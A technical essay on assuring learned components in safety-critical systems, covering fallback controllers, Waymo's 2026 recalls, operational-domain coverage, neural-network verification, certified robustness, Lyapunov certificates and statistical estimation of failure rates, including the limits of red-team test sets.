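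The timing argument for checking in several stages is convincing, because a check of the plan at 2:00 cannot reveal that Room 15 will close at 2:30. For an operator, checking each fact once it becomes available matters more than having three separately certified layers, which the paper says are necessary.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

A moving vehicle must still be controlled after a monitor finds a problem, so refusing the demand is not enough. In the Simplex pattern, a complex controller that has not been fully verified runs the system in normal conditions, and a much simpler, verified controller serves as a backup. A decision module repeatedly checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe from its current state, and switches to that controller before this becomes impossible.

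On the shuttle, the simple controller might only brake in a straight line. The shuttle needs about 14 meters to stop from 15 mph, so the decision module has to switch to the simple controller while the nearest obstacle is at least that far away, plus a margin for measurement error. If the module switches only when the obstacle is 10 meters away, the shuttle will hit the obstacle at about 11 mph.

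Engineers can prove a good deal about such an arrangement without knowing anything about the neural network, but the proof holds only if its assumptions do. A cyclist who rides out from behind a van 5 meters ahead appears too close for the vehicle to stop in time. The proof also assumes that stopping is safe, which it isn't on a railroad crossing.

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the simple controller will receive data showing the obstacle. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) examines designs in which a safety check uses the same perception system as the main controller. If that system misses a pedestrian, the check will approve a path straight through them, even if engineers have verified the check perfectly.

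Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want the last line of defense to be a conventionally engineered guard with its own sensors. This is practical for a vehicle confined to a small area. On public roads, a guard without machine learning can perceive its surroundings only crudely, so it may intervene too often. They imagine a car whose main system recognizes a cardboard box ahead and prepares to drive over it, while the guard detects only an unidentified obstacle and brakes hard.

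They propose adding a middle layer between the main system and the guard. This layer may use AI and is more cautious than the main system. In the example, it would change lanes early to avoid the unidentified object. Nuclear power plants similarly have a limitation system that intervenes before the emergency shutdown system has to. The middle layer doesn't need strong assurance, because its purpose is to make the guard's crude interventions rare enough to tolerate.

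They also propose making the guard's task easier by dividing the domain into "micro-ODDs", a term from earlier work. Each micro-ODD is a small set of conditions suited to one guard, and engineers assure each guard only for its own conditions. In traffic, the guard might be a forward-looking radar connected to the emergency brake. On a highway, it might use cameras, processed without AI, to look farther ahead, and it would reduce speed instead of braking hard. A detector determines which micro-ODD the car is in and selects the matching guard.

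This makes safety depend partly on the detector. Suppose the right guard fails in one dangerous situation in 1,000, but the detector selects the wrong guard once in 100, and a wrong guard gives no protection. The system then fails in about 1.1 percent of dangerous situations, mostly because of the detector. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the detector needs its own assurance and think its task may be simple enough to do without AI. That is plausible for the hospital loop, where GPS can distinguish the parking lot from the crossing, but less so for the billing assistant, whose micro-ODDs would be topics of conversation.

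The assistant has no equivalent of a brake either, because nobody can write a short verified program that explains every bill correctly. Its fallback has to do something simpler than explain the bill, such as display it or transfer the customer to a member of staff.

### Two boundary failures on the road

Waymo's robotaxis had trouble with two boundaries in 2026, one involving floodwater and the other closed freeway lanes.

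*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes an unoccupied car that reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on April 20. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo narrowed the approved scope of operation for the 3,791 affected vehicles, using weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads.

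A month later, on May 20, another unoccupied Waymo car drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. According to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, the car reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any flash-flood alert. Waymo told AJC (2026), Atlanta's daily newspaper, that such alerts were only one input to its weather monitoring. During the storm, a different Waymo carrying a journalist from the paper got stuck three times and entered one flooded road at normal speed. Waymo halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and service in San Antonio was already paused.

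The narrower domain depended on someone predicting where floods were likely, and this flood came before the prediction. Without it, safety depended on the car reliably stopping at the water, and Waymo was still developing the software for that. Suspending service whenever storms threaten is safer, but the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, quoted in TTNews, objects that a robotaxi service has to function in bad weather in the long term because the rest of the world does.

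NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six occasions in April when Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. According to the report, the software put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on June 16 and started returning to freeways on June 25.

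Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways starting November 11. The DMV cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" despite earlier corrective measures, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101. On November 30, Waymo issued two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, one for entering closed freeway lanes and one for failing to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

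An operator can add a planned closure to the map the night before, but cones that a crew set out an hour ago may not be on any map, so the car has to recognize them. For those closures, enforcing the boundary depends on the same kind of learned perception that the boundary is supposed to protect. The recall reports give the number of incidents but not the miles driven, so they don't show how often this happens per trip.

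### Can a learned component tell when it has left its domain?

Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, believe that the conditions in which a neural network works may be quite different from the ones people write down, because the network processes arrays of numbers. It might handle fog without difficulty but fail when it encounters a painted wall. In one of their examples, an object detector classified street art on a building as a bus. In another, the automated test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 kept changing its classification of her and lost track of her path each time. They warn that adding detail to the written ODD covers a few more cases at best and may create false confidence.

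Independent instruments can detect the domain's boundary for the component, provided they can measure the relevant attribute. A clock can show that it is night, and a GPS receiver can show that the shuttle has left the loop, even when the network's output is wrong. These instruments do not help with the painted wall, because it lies inside the written domain.

Monitors that observe the model are meant to cover such cases, but they can fail when the model does. The detector was wrong on 81.6 percent of the landing images with severe noise. The monitor that used the detector's internal values refused only a small share of those wrong cases, equal to 4.7 percent of all the severely noisy images. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that such monitors are sensitive to whatever disturbs the model and advise filtering out abnormal inputs first.

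Bloomfield and Rushby's approach avoids part of the question. A radar-triggered brake only has to detect that something solid is ahead, without establishing what it is or whether the car has left its domain. The objection is much weaker where such a guard exists, but it remains strong for floodwater, hand signals and customers' questions, which nobody can yet interpret with a simple instrument.

Ryan and McDermid propose examining the trained model to find the conditions in which it actually works, then building monitors for the gaps between those conditions and the written ODD. They are unsure whether this is feasible. If it is, it would be much more useful with a frozen configuration, because retraining can move the gaps and force engineers to repeat the search.

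## How is a region of stable behaviour found and verified?

Ryan and McDermid's proposal depends on finding out where a trained model works. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that a model only approximates its ODD and so covers part of it inadequately. The patient with the IV stand may be in that part.

Engineers have three main ways to find or prove where a frozen system is stable, and each uses "stable" in a different sense. They can test the domain piece by piece to look for a region where the failure rate stays about the same whatever the mix of conditions. They can check that the result stays acceptable after small changes to an input, such as rewording a question, which extends repeatability from identical inputs to nearly identical ones. For a learned controller, they can prove that the physical process it controls stays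 within bounds.

### Mapping the domain cell by cell

Suppose engineers divide the hospital shuttle's ODD into four levels of light, three of rain and three of speed. This gives 36 combinations, or cells, which they can test one at a time. If the shuttle fails on one trip in 1,000 in every cell, its failure rate will stay at one in 1,000 however the hospital changes the timetable. If it fails more often in the low-sun cells, its failure rate will vary with the season, and removing those cells from the ODD will make the rate lower and steadier.

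The number of cells grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten attributes with ten ranges each give 10 billion cells. One shortcut is to test every pair of values, such as a wet road with low sun, instead of every full combination. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests cover every pair. Those tests might still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a wet road, low sun and a pedestrian in a dark coat.

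EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, wants developers to show that their test data cover the whole ODD, but its guidance doesn't specify how to measure this. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that reduces the number of cells the tests must cover. Engineers first merge related attributes, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. They then work out how the remaining attributes depend on one another and use this to rule out combinations that are impossible or harmless. They divide what is left into cells, using smaller cells where safety is more sensitive to an attribute's value. Finally, they check which cells contain at least one test case and create new tests for the empty ones.

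The researchers applied this to VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend. It has few variables, so they skipped the merging step.

| Variable | Range | Divisions at first | Divisions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude difference | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
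| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | Nine possibilities | 9 | 1 |
| Total cells | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

Physics allowed a further cut. With the other aircraft in level flight, the gap can close by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. A near collision means a gap of less than 100 feet. With τ seconds left, the two aircraft can come that close only if the altitude difference is no more than

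100 + 53.3τ feet

At ten seconds the limit is 633 feet, so the tests can leave out larger gaps. Stefani and colleagues also removed encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart. This left 76,416 cells.

The researchers compared these cells with 1.97 million records from their earlier simulations. The records occupied only 2,001 of the cells, or 2.62 percent. This is unsurprising because those simulations were not designed for coverage, but it shows that a large data set can repeat the same few conditions. Before the physical cut, the records occupied 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, an average of about 305 records per occupied cell.

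The physical limit on the altitude gap is well justified. The much larger cut, from 55 million cells to 192,000, came mostly from holding the other aircraft's vertical speed at zero. Full coverage of the 76,416 cells would therefore leave out every encounter in which the other aircraft is climbing or descending. Removing encounters where the aircraft are moving apart also assumes that the system will not wrongly issue a climb instruction to a pilot who is descending safely.

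Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that covering a cell shows only that it was tested, not that the system behaves correctly there. One test per cell is weak evidence, because a system that fails on a tenth of the demands in a cell will pass a single test nine times out of ten. The network may also represent conditions from different cells similarly, so tests spread evenly across the ODD may not be spread evenly across the network's internal representations.

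### Searching for weak cells

Where a complete grid is too large to test, engineers can divide the domain at points where the task changes. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, split a rail route into sections and started a new test scenario wherever a new element, such as a signal, appeared. Each section is a small operational design domain with its own tests.

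Images are harder to sort into cells, because a photograph rarely comes with a label for each condition it shows. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses a general-purpose image model to add these labels, along dimensions that safety experts choose as part of the ODD. It then searches combinations of labels for those on which the network under test performs worst. The method found systematic weaknesses in several publicly available vision models. It can only find weaknesses along the chosen dimensions, and it relies on the image model's labels being correct.

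Engineers also have to decide how to distribute their tests. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) compares dividing tests equally among the cells of a domain with sampling them from ordinary driving. Suppose there are 20 cells and 1,000 tests, all the failures occur in one cell, and each test there has a 5 percent chance of revealing the problem. If that cell accounts for 1 percent of real trips, sampling from ordinary driving puts about ten tests there and misses the problem about 60 percent of the time. Equal division puts 50 tests there and misses it about 8 percent of the time. If the cell instead accounts for 30 percent of trips, sampling from ordinary driving puts about 300 tests there and is almost certain to find the problem.

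Zhao compares searching for faults to driving practice and assessing reliability to the driving exam. During practice, an instructor repeats the maneuvers a learner finds hard, so the mix of maneuvers differs from everyday driving and the results do not directly give a failure rate.

Once engineers know which cells are weak, they can redraw the boundary. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (2025) uses decision trees to do this for automated parking. The trees learn simple rules from records of past operation. For the shuttle, such a rule might exclude trips with less than 2,000 lux of light and more than 1 millimeter of rain. People can read these rules and enforce them with ordinary software.

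A region of stable behaviour may have no sharp edge. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, reported that the performance of the tested models fell gradually as inputs moved away from the design conditions. Where to draw the boundary then depends on the failure rate the operator can accept. Lohn also pointed out that the leading image classifiers of the time failed on more than one image in 100 even inside their design conditions, so excluding unusual images could not have made them reliable enough for most safety-critical uses.

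If engineers shrink a domain to fit test results, they need to run new tests on the smaller domain. Suppose a detector fails on 5 percent of images in each of 100 cells, and engineers test it ten times in each. It will pass all ten tests in about 60 cells by chance. If the engineers keep only those cells, their records will show no failures, but the detector will still fail on 5 percent of images in use.

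### Small changes that should not matter

Every cell still contains many different inputs. Two photographs of the same pedestrian may differ slightly in brightness, and two customers may ask about the same late fee in different words. A system is locally robust at an input if it gives an acceptable result for that input and every input close to it. "Close" must be defined for each kind of input. For an image, it often means that no pixel value changes by more than a few steps on a scale from 0 to 255. For a question, it might include any rewording that a customer would consider equivalent.

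Nobody can list every rewording of a task, so Zhao favors a probabilistic version of local robustness, such as the chance that the assistant succeeds on a randomly chosen rewording. If the assistant explains the late fee correctly for 19 of 20 such rewordings, its estimated local robustness on that task is 95 percent.

Early measurements showed that changing the prompt could greatly change a language model's results. Besides the 76-point difference between prompt formats for LLaMA-2-13B, Sclar and colleagues found differences of up to 56 points for GPT-3.5, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), although the median across 53 tasks was 6.4 points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites another test in which Llama-2-70B-chat's accuracy varied by 45 points between its best and worst prompts. It also describes an evaluation of 20 models on 39 tasks, in which paraphrasing the instructions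 changed which models performed best.

More recent tests show the same problem. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing only the separator between the examples in a prompt could shift accuracy by 30 points. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) collected 140,000 answers from four models on seven tasks, using five ways of specifying the answer's format. Sensitivity differed sharply among the models, and much of the difference in accuracy came from whether the scoring software could read the answer.

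That last finding is fairly good news for the phone company, because software can force an answer into a required form, though it can do less when a model misunderstands an unusual wording. More capable models seem to help. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a comparison in which GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5, but still sensitive. No single format was best for both, so the company needs to test its own model with its own prompts.

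### Proving that no small change matters

Neural-network verification tries to cover every permitted change to an input with one proof, because testing even a thousand slightly altered images does not rule out a failure on the next one. A separate program, the verifier, starts with the range of each input value and calculates the range that each layer of the network can produce. For example, if a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2a − b must be between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is still above the highest possible score for "clear road", no permitted change can make the network classify the pedestrian as clear road.

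These ranges are often too wide. If x is between 0 and 1, simple interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. Verifiers use tighter bounds that keep track of how quantities depend on each other. If the bounds are still inconclusive, verifiers split the problem into smaller parts. In the example, splitting the range of x in half narrows the result to between −0.5 and 0.5. Repeated splitting can decide many hard cases, but the number of parts may grow exponentially.

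*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports how well current verification tools perform. Each task combined a network, a property to check and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, either proved the property or found a counterexample in 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 tasks. Vibecheck, which a two-person team built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

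Researchers trained a set of image classifiers to be easy to verify, then tested how much robustness such tools could prove. They checked 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Image set | Largest change to each pixel value | Correct on the original image | Proved correct under every permitted change | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
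| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

A shadow across a pedestrian changes pixels by much more than 2/255, and raising the allowed change to just 8/255 nearly halves the share of CIFAR-10 images with a proof of stability.

A network's size only partly determines how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN decided all 18 tasks for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 61.5 percent of the tasks for two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, partly because the transformer benchmark's designers had removed the easy tasks. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks. That result needs checking because the designers had also removed most cases with counterexamples, so the benchmark would rarely expose a false proof. The organizers also penalized ACT for ten answers on other benchmarks.

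Verification can cover much larger regions when a network has few inputs. Three tools decided all 186 tasks for a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs each. Such tasks can cover a range of altitudes and speeds instead of tiny changes to one image.

The proofs also depend on the verifier being correct and on the arithmetic it assumes. The organizers recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools, including the winner. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its numbers, so a case very close to the decision boundary can be classified differently on another computer.

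Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard verification software has to fit the network's weights and the matrices for its bounds on a single GPU. They adapt methods from model training to spread the work over several GPUs.

Stable regions are harder to certify for language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested whether GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, would predict the same next token if the numbers representing the input words changed by up to 0.002. With a safety factor of 1.5, the method certified 54 percent of the 50 inputs tested, but some certificates were wrong. A factor of 2 eliminated the errors in these tests but reduced the certified share to 40 percent. Because the researchers chose the factor by experiment,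 the result is evidence of robustness rather than a proof. The tested range is also too small to cover replacing a word with a synonym, which would change the numbers by far more than 0.002.

### Building robustness into the classifier

Developers can instead design a network whose output cannot change quickly. Suppose a network gives a score f(x), and the sign of the score decides between "pedestrian" and "clear road". If changing the input by a distance d can change the score by at most K × d, the decision cannot change within a distance of

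|f(x)| / K

K is a Lipschitz bound. Developers can calculate one for the whole network by multiplying the bounds for its layers, but the product is often far too large to be useful. Ten layers that can each double a distance give a bound of 1,024. A score of 3 would then guarantee a distance of only 0.003, compared with 3 if no layer stretched distances.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) therefore build networks from operations that never stretch distances, such as rotations and shifts. They trained models with 1 to 2 billion parameters for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where most earlier systems of this kind had at most 32 million. They report that certified accuracy improved by up to 8 percent over earlier Lipschitz models at a distance of 1. For an image with about 150,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, that distance allows one value to change from 0 to 1, or every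 value to change by about 0.0026.

Randomized smoothing works with almost any classifier. The system adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common answer has probability p, which must be above one half, no change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter that answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, a probability of 99 percent guarantees a distance of about 1.16, and 80 percent guarantees about 0.42. The guarantee holds because noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily, so moving from one image to the other can change p only gradually.

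Developers have to estimate p from samples, so they use a cautious lower bound, and the guarantee holds only with high probability. It also applies only to the most common answer over many noisy copies of an image, not to the original network's answer on a single image. According to *RRISE* (2026), an early application used up to 100,000 samples per ImageNet image and more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 images, or nearly two minutes each. Newer methods need less computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes one that ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, though only for the tiny images of CIFAR-10.

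Text has no direct equivalent of slightly noisy pixels, so researchers have blanked out random words instead. *CluCERT* (2025) notes that running a large language model on many altered versions takes a lot of computation. Its method first filters the text to keep the core meaning, then calculates the guarantee for the filtered version. For the billing assistant, this would help only if the filter never dropped an important word, such as the "not" in "I did not order this."

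### Certificates for learned controllers

A steering network might respond robustly to each camera image and still let small errors accumulate, so that the shuttle weaves more and more widely. Control engineers can rule this out with a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number V(x) to each state x of the system. A state might consist of the shuttle's distance from the center of its lane and its heading error, with x = 0 as the target state.

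For a system that moves in steps, the function must meet three conditions:

- V(0) = 0.
- V(x) > 0 for every other state.
- V(next state) < V(x) for every state in the region except the target.

V works like height in a bowl. If every step takes the system lower, it cannot climb out, and under mild conditions it eventually settles at the bottom. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that engineers can establish this without solving the equations of motion.

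Even if the conditions hold throughout a region, a step could lower V and still carry the system outside it, where nobody has checked the conditions. Engineers therefore find the lowest value of V, c*, among the outside states that the system could reach in one step. They then choose a smaller number c and keep only the states in the region where V(x) < c, which form a sublevel set. A step from any state in this set lowers V, so V stays below c. The system cannot have left the region, because every outside state within reach has a V of at least c*. It must still be in the set, and the same argument applies to every later step.

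A simple example is the system

x(next) = x³, with V(x) = x²

V decreases when x⁶ < x², which is true for every x between −1 and 1 except 0.

| Step | Start at 0.9 | V | Start at 1.1 | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.1 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.531 | 1.331 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 0.387 | 0.150 | 2.36 | 5.56 |
| 3 | 0.058 | 0.003 | 13.1 | 172 |

The region of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to the target, which here is every x between −1 and 1. The system is perfectly repeatable both inside and outside this region, but it is stable in the control engineer's sense only inside it.

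Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) train a neural controller together with a neural Lyapunov function V in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*. They design V so that it always meets the first two conditions, and they verify the third, that V decreases, by dividing the region into boxes. For each box, an optimization program calculates an upper bound on the change in V. If the bound is negative, V decreases everywhere in the box. After certifying the original region, they try to extend it outward ring by ring until a proof fails.

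Controllers with 177 parameters were tested on two simulated systems. In one, the controller balances an upside-down pendulum weighing 0.15 kilograms. In the other, it steers a vehicle at 2 meters per second around a circle with a radius of 10 meters. The table shows the average certified area over five runs for the best-performing neural design, which has 342 parameters, and for a simple quadratic function.

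| System | Quadratic function | Neural function |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, original region | 60.5 | 132.3 |
| Pendulum, after expansion | 323.8 | 820.7 |
| Vehicle, original region | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| Vehicle, after expansion | 55.8 | 24.2 |

The neural function more than doubled the certified area for the pendulum. For the vehicle, the simple function gave a much larger area after expansion, so a more flexible certificate is not always better. Training and verifying the neural designs in the table took an average of 4.3 minutes for the pendulum and 2.6 minutes for the vehicle.

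Both systems have only two state variables. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) notes that exact verification is hard to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks. In the 2026 competition, two tools decided all 80 tasks for a simulated quadrotor drone with six state variables, but no other tool decided more than nine.

The proofs of Ledesma Martin and Pauli also leave out a small area around the target, where V changes too little for reliable calculation. With some further assumptions, engineers can show that the system stays near the target, but not that it settles exactly there. This gap is minor for a shuttle that needs to stay within a few centimeters of its line.

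A certified region may also be smaller than the true one. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a learned controller holds an iron ball at a set height. The area where the Lyapunov function V decreased was larger than any sublevel set that fit inside it, and the controller worked over a larger region than the proof guaranteed. An operator who treats the certified region as the ODD therefore excludes some conditions in which the controller would have worked.

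### When the specification or the model is wrong

Each kind of result covers only what the engineers wrote down.

| Approach | What a good result covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Testing cell by cell | The cases tested in each listed combination of conditions | Conditions nobody listed, and rare failures within a cell |
| Local robustness | Permitted changes to the inputs examined | Larger or different changes, and inputs nobody examined |
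| Lyapunov certificate | The motion of the modeled system from states in the certified region | Wrong measurements of the state, and forces missing from the model |

A robust system can still be wrong. For example, a network that labels every image "clear road" is perfectly robust. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct answers, but someone still has to decide which changes should leave the answer the same. Requests for a credit of $50 and a credit of $500 differ by one character, and the billing assistant should treat them differently.

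A modest error in the model of a system can make a Lyapunov certificate fail. Suppose the true equation in the example is x(next) = 1.2x³. Starting at 0.95, the model predicts 0.857, 0.630 and 0.250, but the real system goes to 1.03, 1.31 and 2.68. The proof is still valid for the model, but it doesn't apply to the real system. The quadrotor tasks in the competition carry the same risk, because they use a small neural network to model the drone's dynamics.

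Verifying a camera-based system also requires a model of the images its camera will receive. The competition included a controller that keeps an aircraft on the center line of a taxiway. Earlier researchers had joined this controller to a network that generates camera images from the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that represent all other variation in the scene. This reduced the problem to four inputs, and nine tools decided all 60 tasks. The proofs cover only images that the network can generate, so they do not apply to a wet taxiway with glare if the network never generates one.

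Engineers can protect against modeling errors of a known size by proving the property for a range of models. If the factor in front of x³ might be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2, the certified region shrinks from (−1, 1) to about (−0.91, 0.91), which no longer includes 0.95. Engineers still have to measure the real system to show that the factor stays within that range. Proving the property for more models does not address anything the specification omits. For example, a certificate that the shuttle will return to the center of its lane still holds when a pedestrian is standing there.

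## How is a failure probability estimated inside the domain?

To estimate the shuttle's probability of failure on demand (PFD), the share of its trips that go wrong, engineers have to run the system on many demands and count the failures. A proof that the shuttle returns to the center of its lane does not establish that share.

Fault-finding tests concentrate on hard cases, so engineers have to adjust their results to match the operational profile. Suppose low sun affects 2 percent of the shuttle's trips, but engineers run 500 test trips in low sun and 500 in other conditions. An improved shuttle fails on five of the low-sun trips and none of the others. The raw failure rate is 0.5 percent, which is far too high as an estimate for ordinary use. The engineers can correct it by weighting each group by its share of real trips:

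0.02 × 5/500 + 0.98 × 0/500 = 0.0002, or 0.02 percent

Zhao notes that fault-finding tests can contribute to a reliability estimate through weighting if engineers know how they chose the tests. But weighting cannot make up for untested conditions.

Ready-made test sets are often a poor match for real use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On one measure of similarity, prompts within the test sets averaged 0.18 with one another but only about 0.06 with the real queries. A model could pass every test and still fail often in ordinary use, so engineers can't rely on the results unless they have reason to think the two kinds of prompt cause failures at similar rates. The comparison does not cover real attacks, which the test sets may resemble more closely.

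### What a test without failures shows

In the shuttle example, the 500 trips without a failure contribute zero to the estimate, although the true failure rate on such trips could be well above zero.

If a system has a PFD of p and the demands are independent, the chance that it handles n demands without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers who want 95 percent confidence that the PFD is below a limit p need enough demands to make this chance at most 5 percent:

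(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The table gives the results, along with the number of demands needed if the plan allows one failure. The last column shows the corresponding IEC 61508 safety level, according to Lohn's summary of the standard's requirements for systems that act only occasionally.

| PFD limit | Demands with no failures | Demands with one failure | IEC 61508 level |
|---|---|---|---|
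| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,740 | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 47,400 | 4 |

The "rule of three", a quick approximation, puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 3/n after n failure-free demands. After 500 failure-free shuttle trips, the failure rate could still be about 0.6 percent, 30 times the weighted estimate. Kaur applies the same calculation to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that responds safely to all of them could still have a failure rate of up to 0.57 percent on prompts of that kind.

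The 95 percent describes the test procedure. If a company tests 100 assistants that each fail on exactly one demand in 100, about five of them will pass a 299-demand test by luck. The company must choose the number of demands in advance. If it restarts with a fresh sample after every failure, even a poor assistant will eventually pass.

### When failures are very rare

The number of tests needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure. Lohn lists a rate of one failure in a billion hours for the most critical aviation systems. By the same reasoning, demonstrating that rate takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying around the clock would need about 340 years, and engineers would have to leave the system unchanged throughout.

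Kaur compares two possible harm rates to measure how little clean tests reveal about rare failures. Suppose an assessor thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. If the model passes 520 tests, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50 percent to about 44 percent. For rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean tests would change the odds between a rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two.

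A test that separates good systems from bad ones more sharply would need fewer trials. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team of experts has a 90 percent chance of eliciting a harmful answer from an unsafe model and a 10 percent chance with an acceptable one. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. The same shift would take about 4,400 fixed prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But the team's whole effort counts as one trial, however many prompts it tries. It also shows only whether experts can provoke a failure, not how often customers will encounter one.

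Engineers can sometimes estimate the probability of a rare failure from a more common one that is easier to measure. In Pai's warning system for taxiing aircraft, the detector must miss a No Entry sign on no more than two taxi operations in 10,000. Testing this directly would take about 15,000 failure-free operations. Pai instead derives a requirement for single images. If the system confirms a sign after at least six detections in 12 images, and errors are independent, a network that misses the sign in 10 percent of images will lead the system to miss it about five times in 100,000.

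This makes the target easier to state but does not reduce testing much. Pai calculates that engineers need 26,393 independent samples to estimate the network's error rate to within 1.2 percentage points, using a bound that allows a one-in-1,000 chance of exceeding that margin. Because successive images of one sign look much alike, the samples might have to come from almost as many separate approaches to a sign.

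### Adding evidence from before the test

Assessors usually have some information before testing, which may include records from an earlier version, simulations or an analysis of the code. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with test results. The assessor first assigns probabilities (the prior) to the possible values of the PFD, then updates them as results come in.

The simplest prior treats every PFD from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n successes and no failures, the probability that the next m demands all succeed is then

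(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

If every probability of failure on demand (PFD) is assumed equally likely beforehand, a system with 4,602 successes and no failures has a 99 percent chance of handling the next 46 demands. But this uniform prior is hard to defend, since few engineers think a PFD of 90 percent is as plausible as one of 1 percent. A complete prior also requires far more detailed beliefs than the evidence usually supports.

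In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies. The method then finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the most pessimistic result. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) sets up a typical case. Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that the PFD is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and wants to show that it is no higher than a looser limit b. The worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b, where the system is unacceptable but hardest to catch. After n successes, the lowest possible confidence that the system meets the limit is

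θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

For a goal of 1 in 10,000 and a limit of 1 in 1,000, the number of failure-free demands needed to reach 95 percent confidence depends heavily on θ:

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

In the last row, the assessor accepts the claim before running any tests. A prior can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, but the evidence for the prior must then support the claim in place of the omitted tests.

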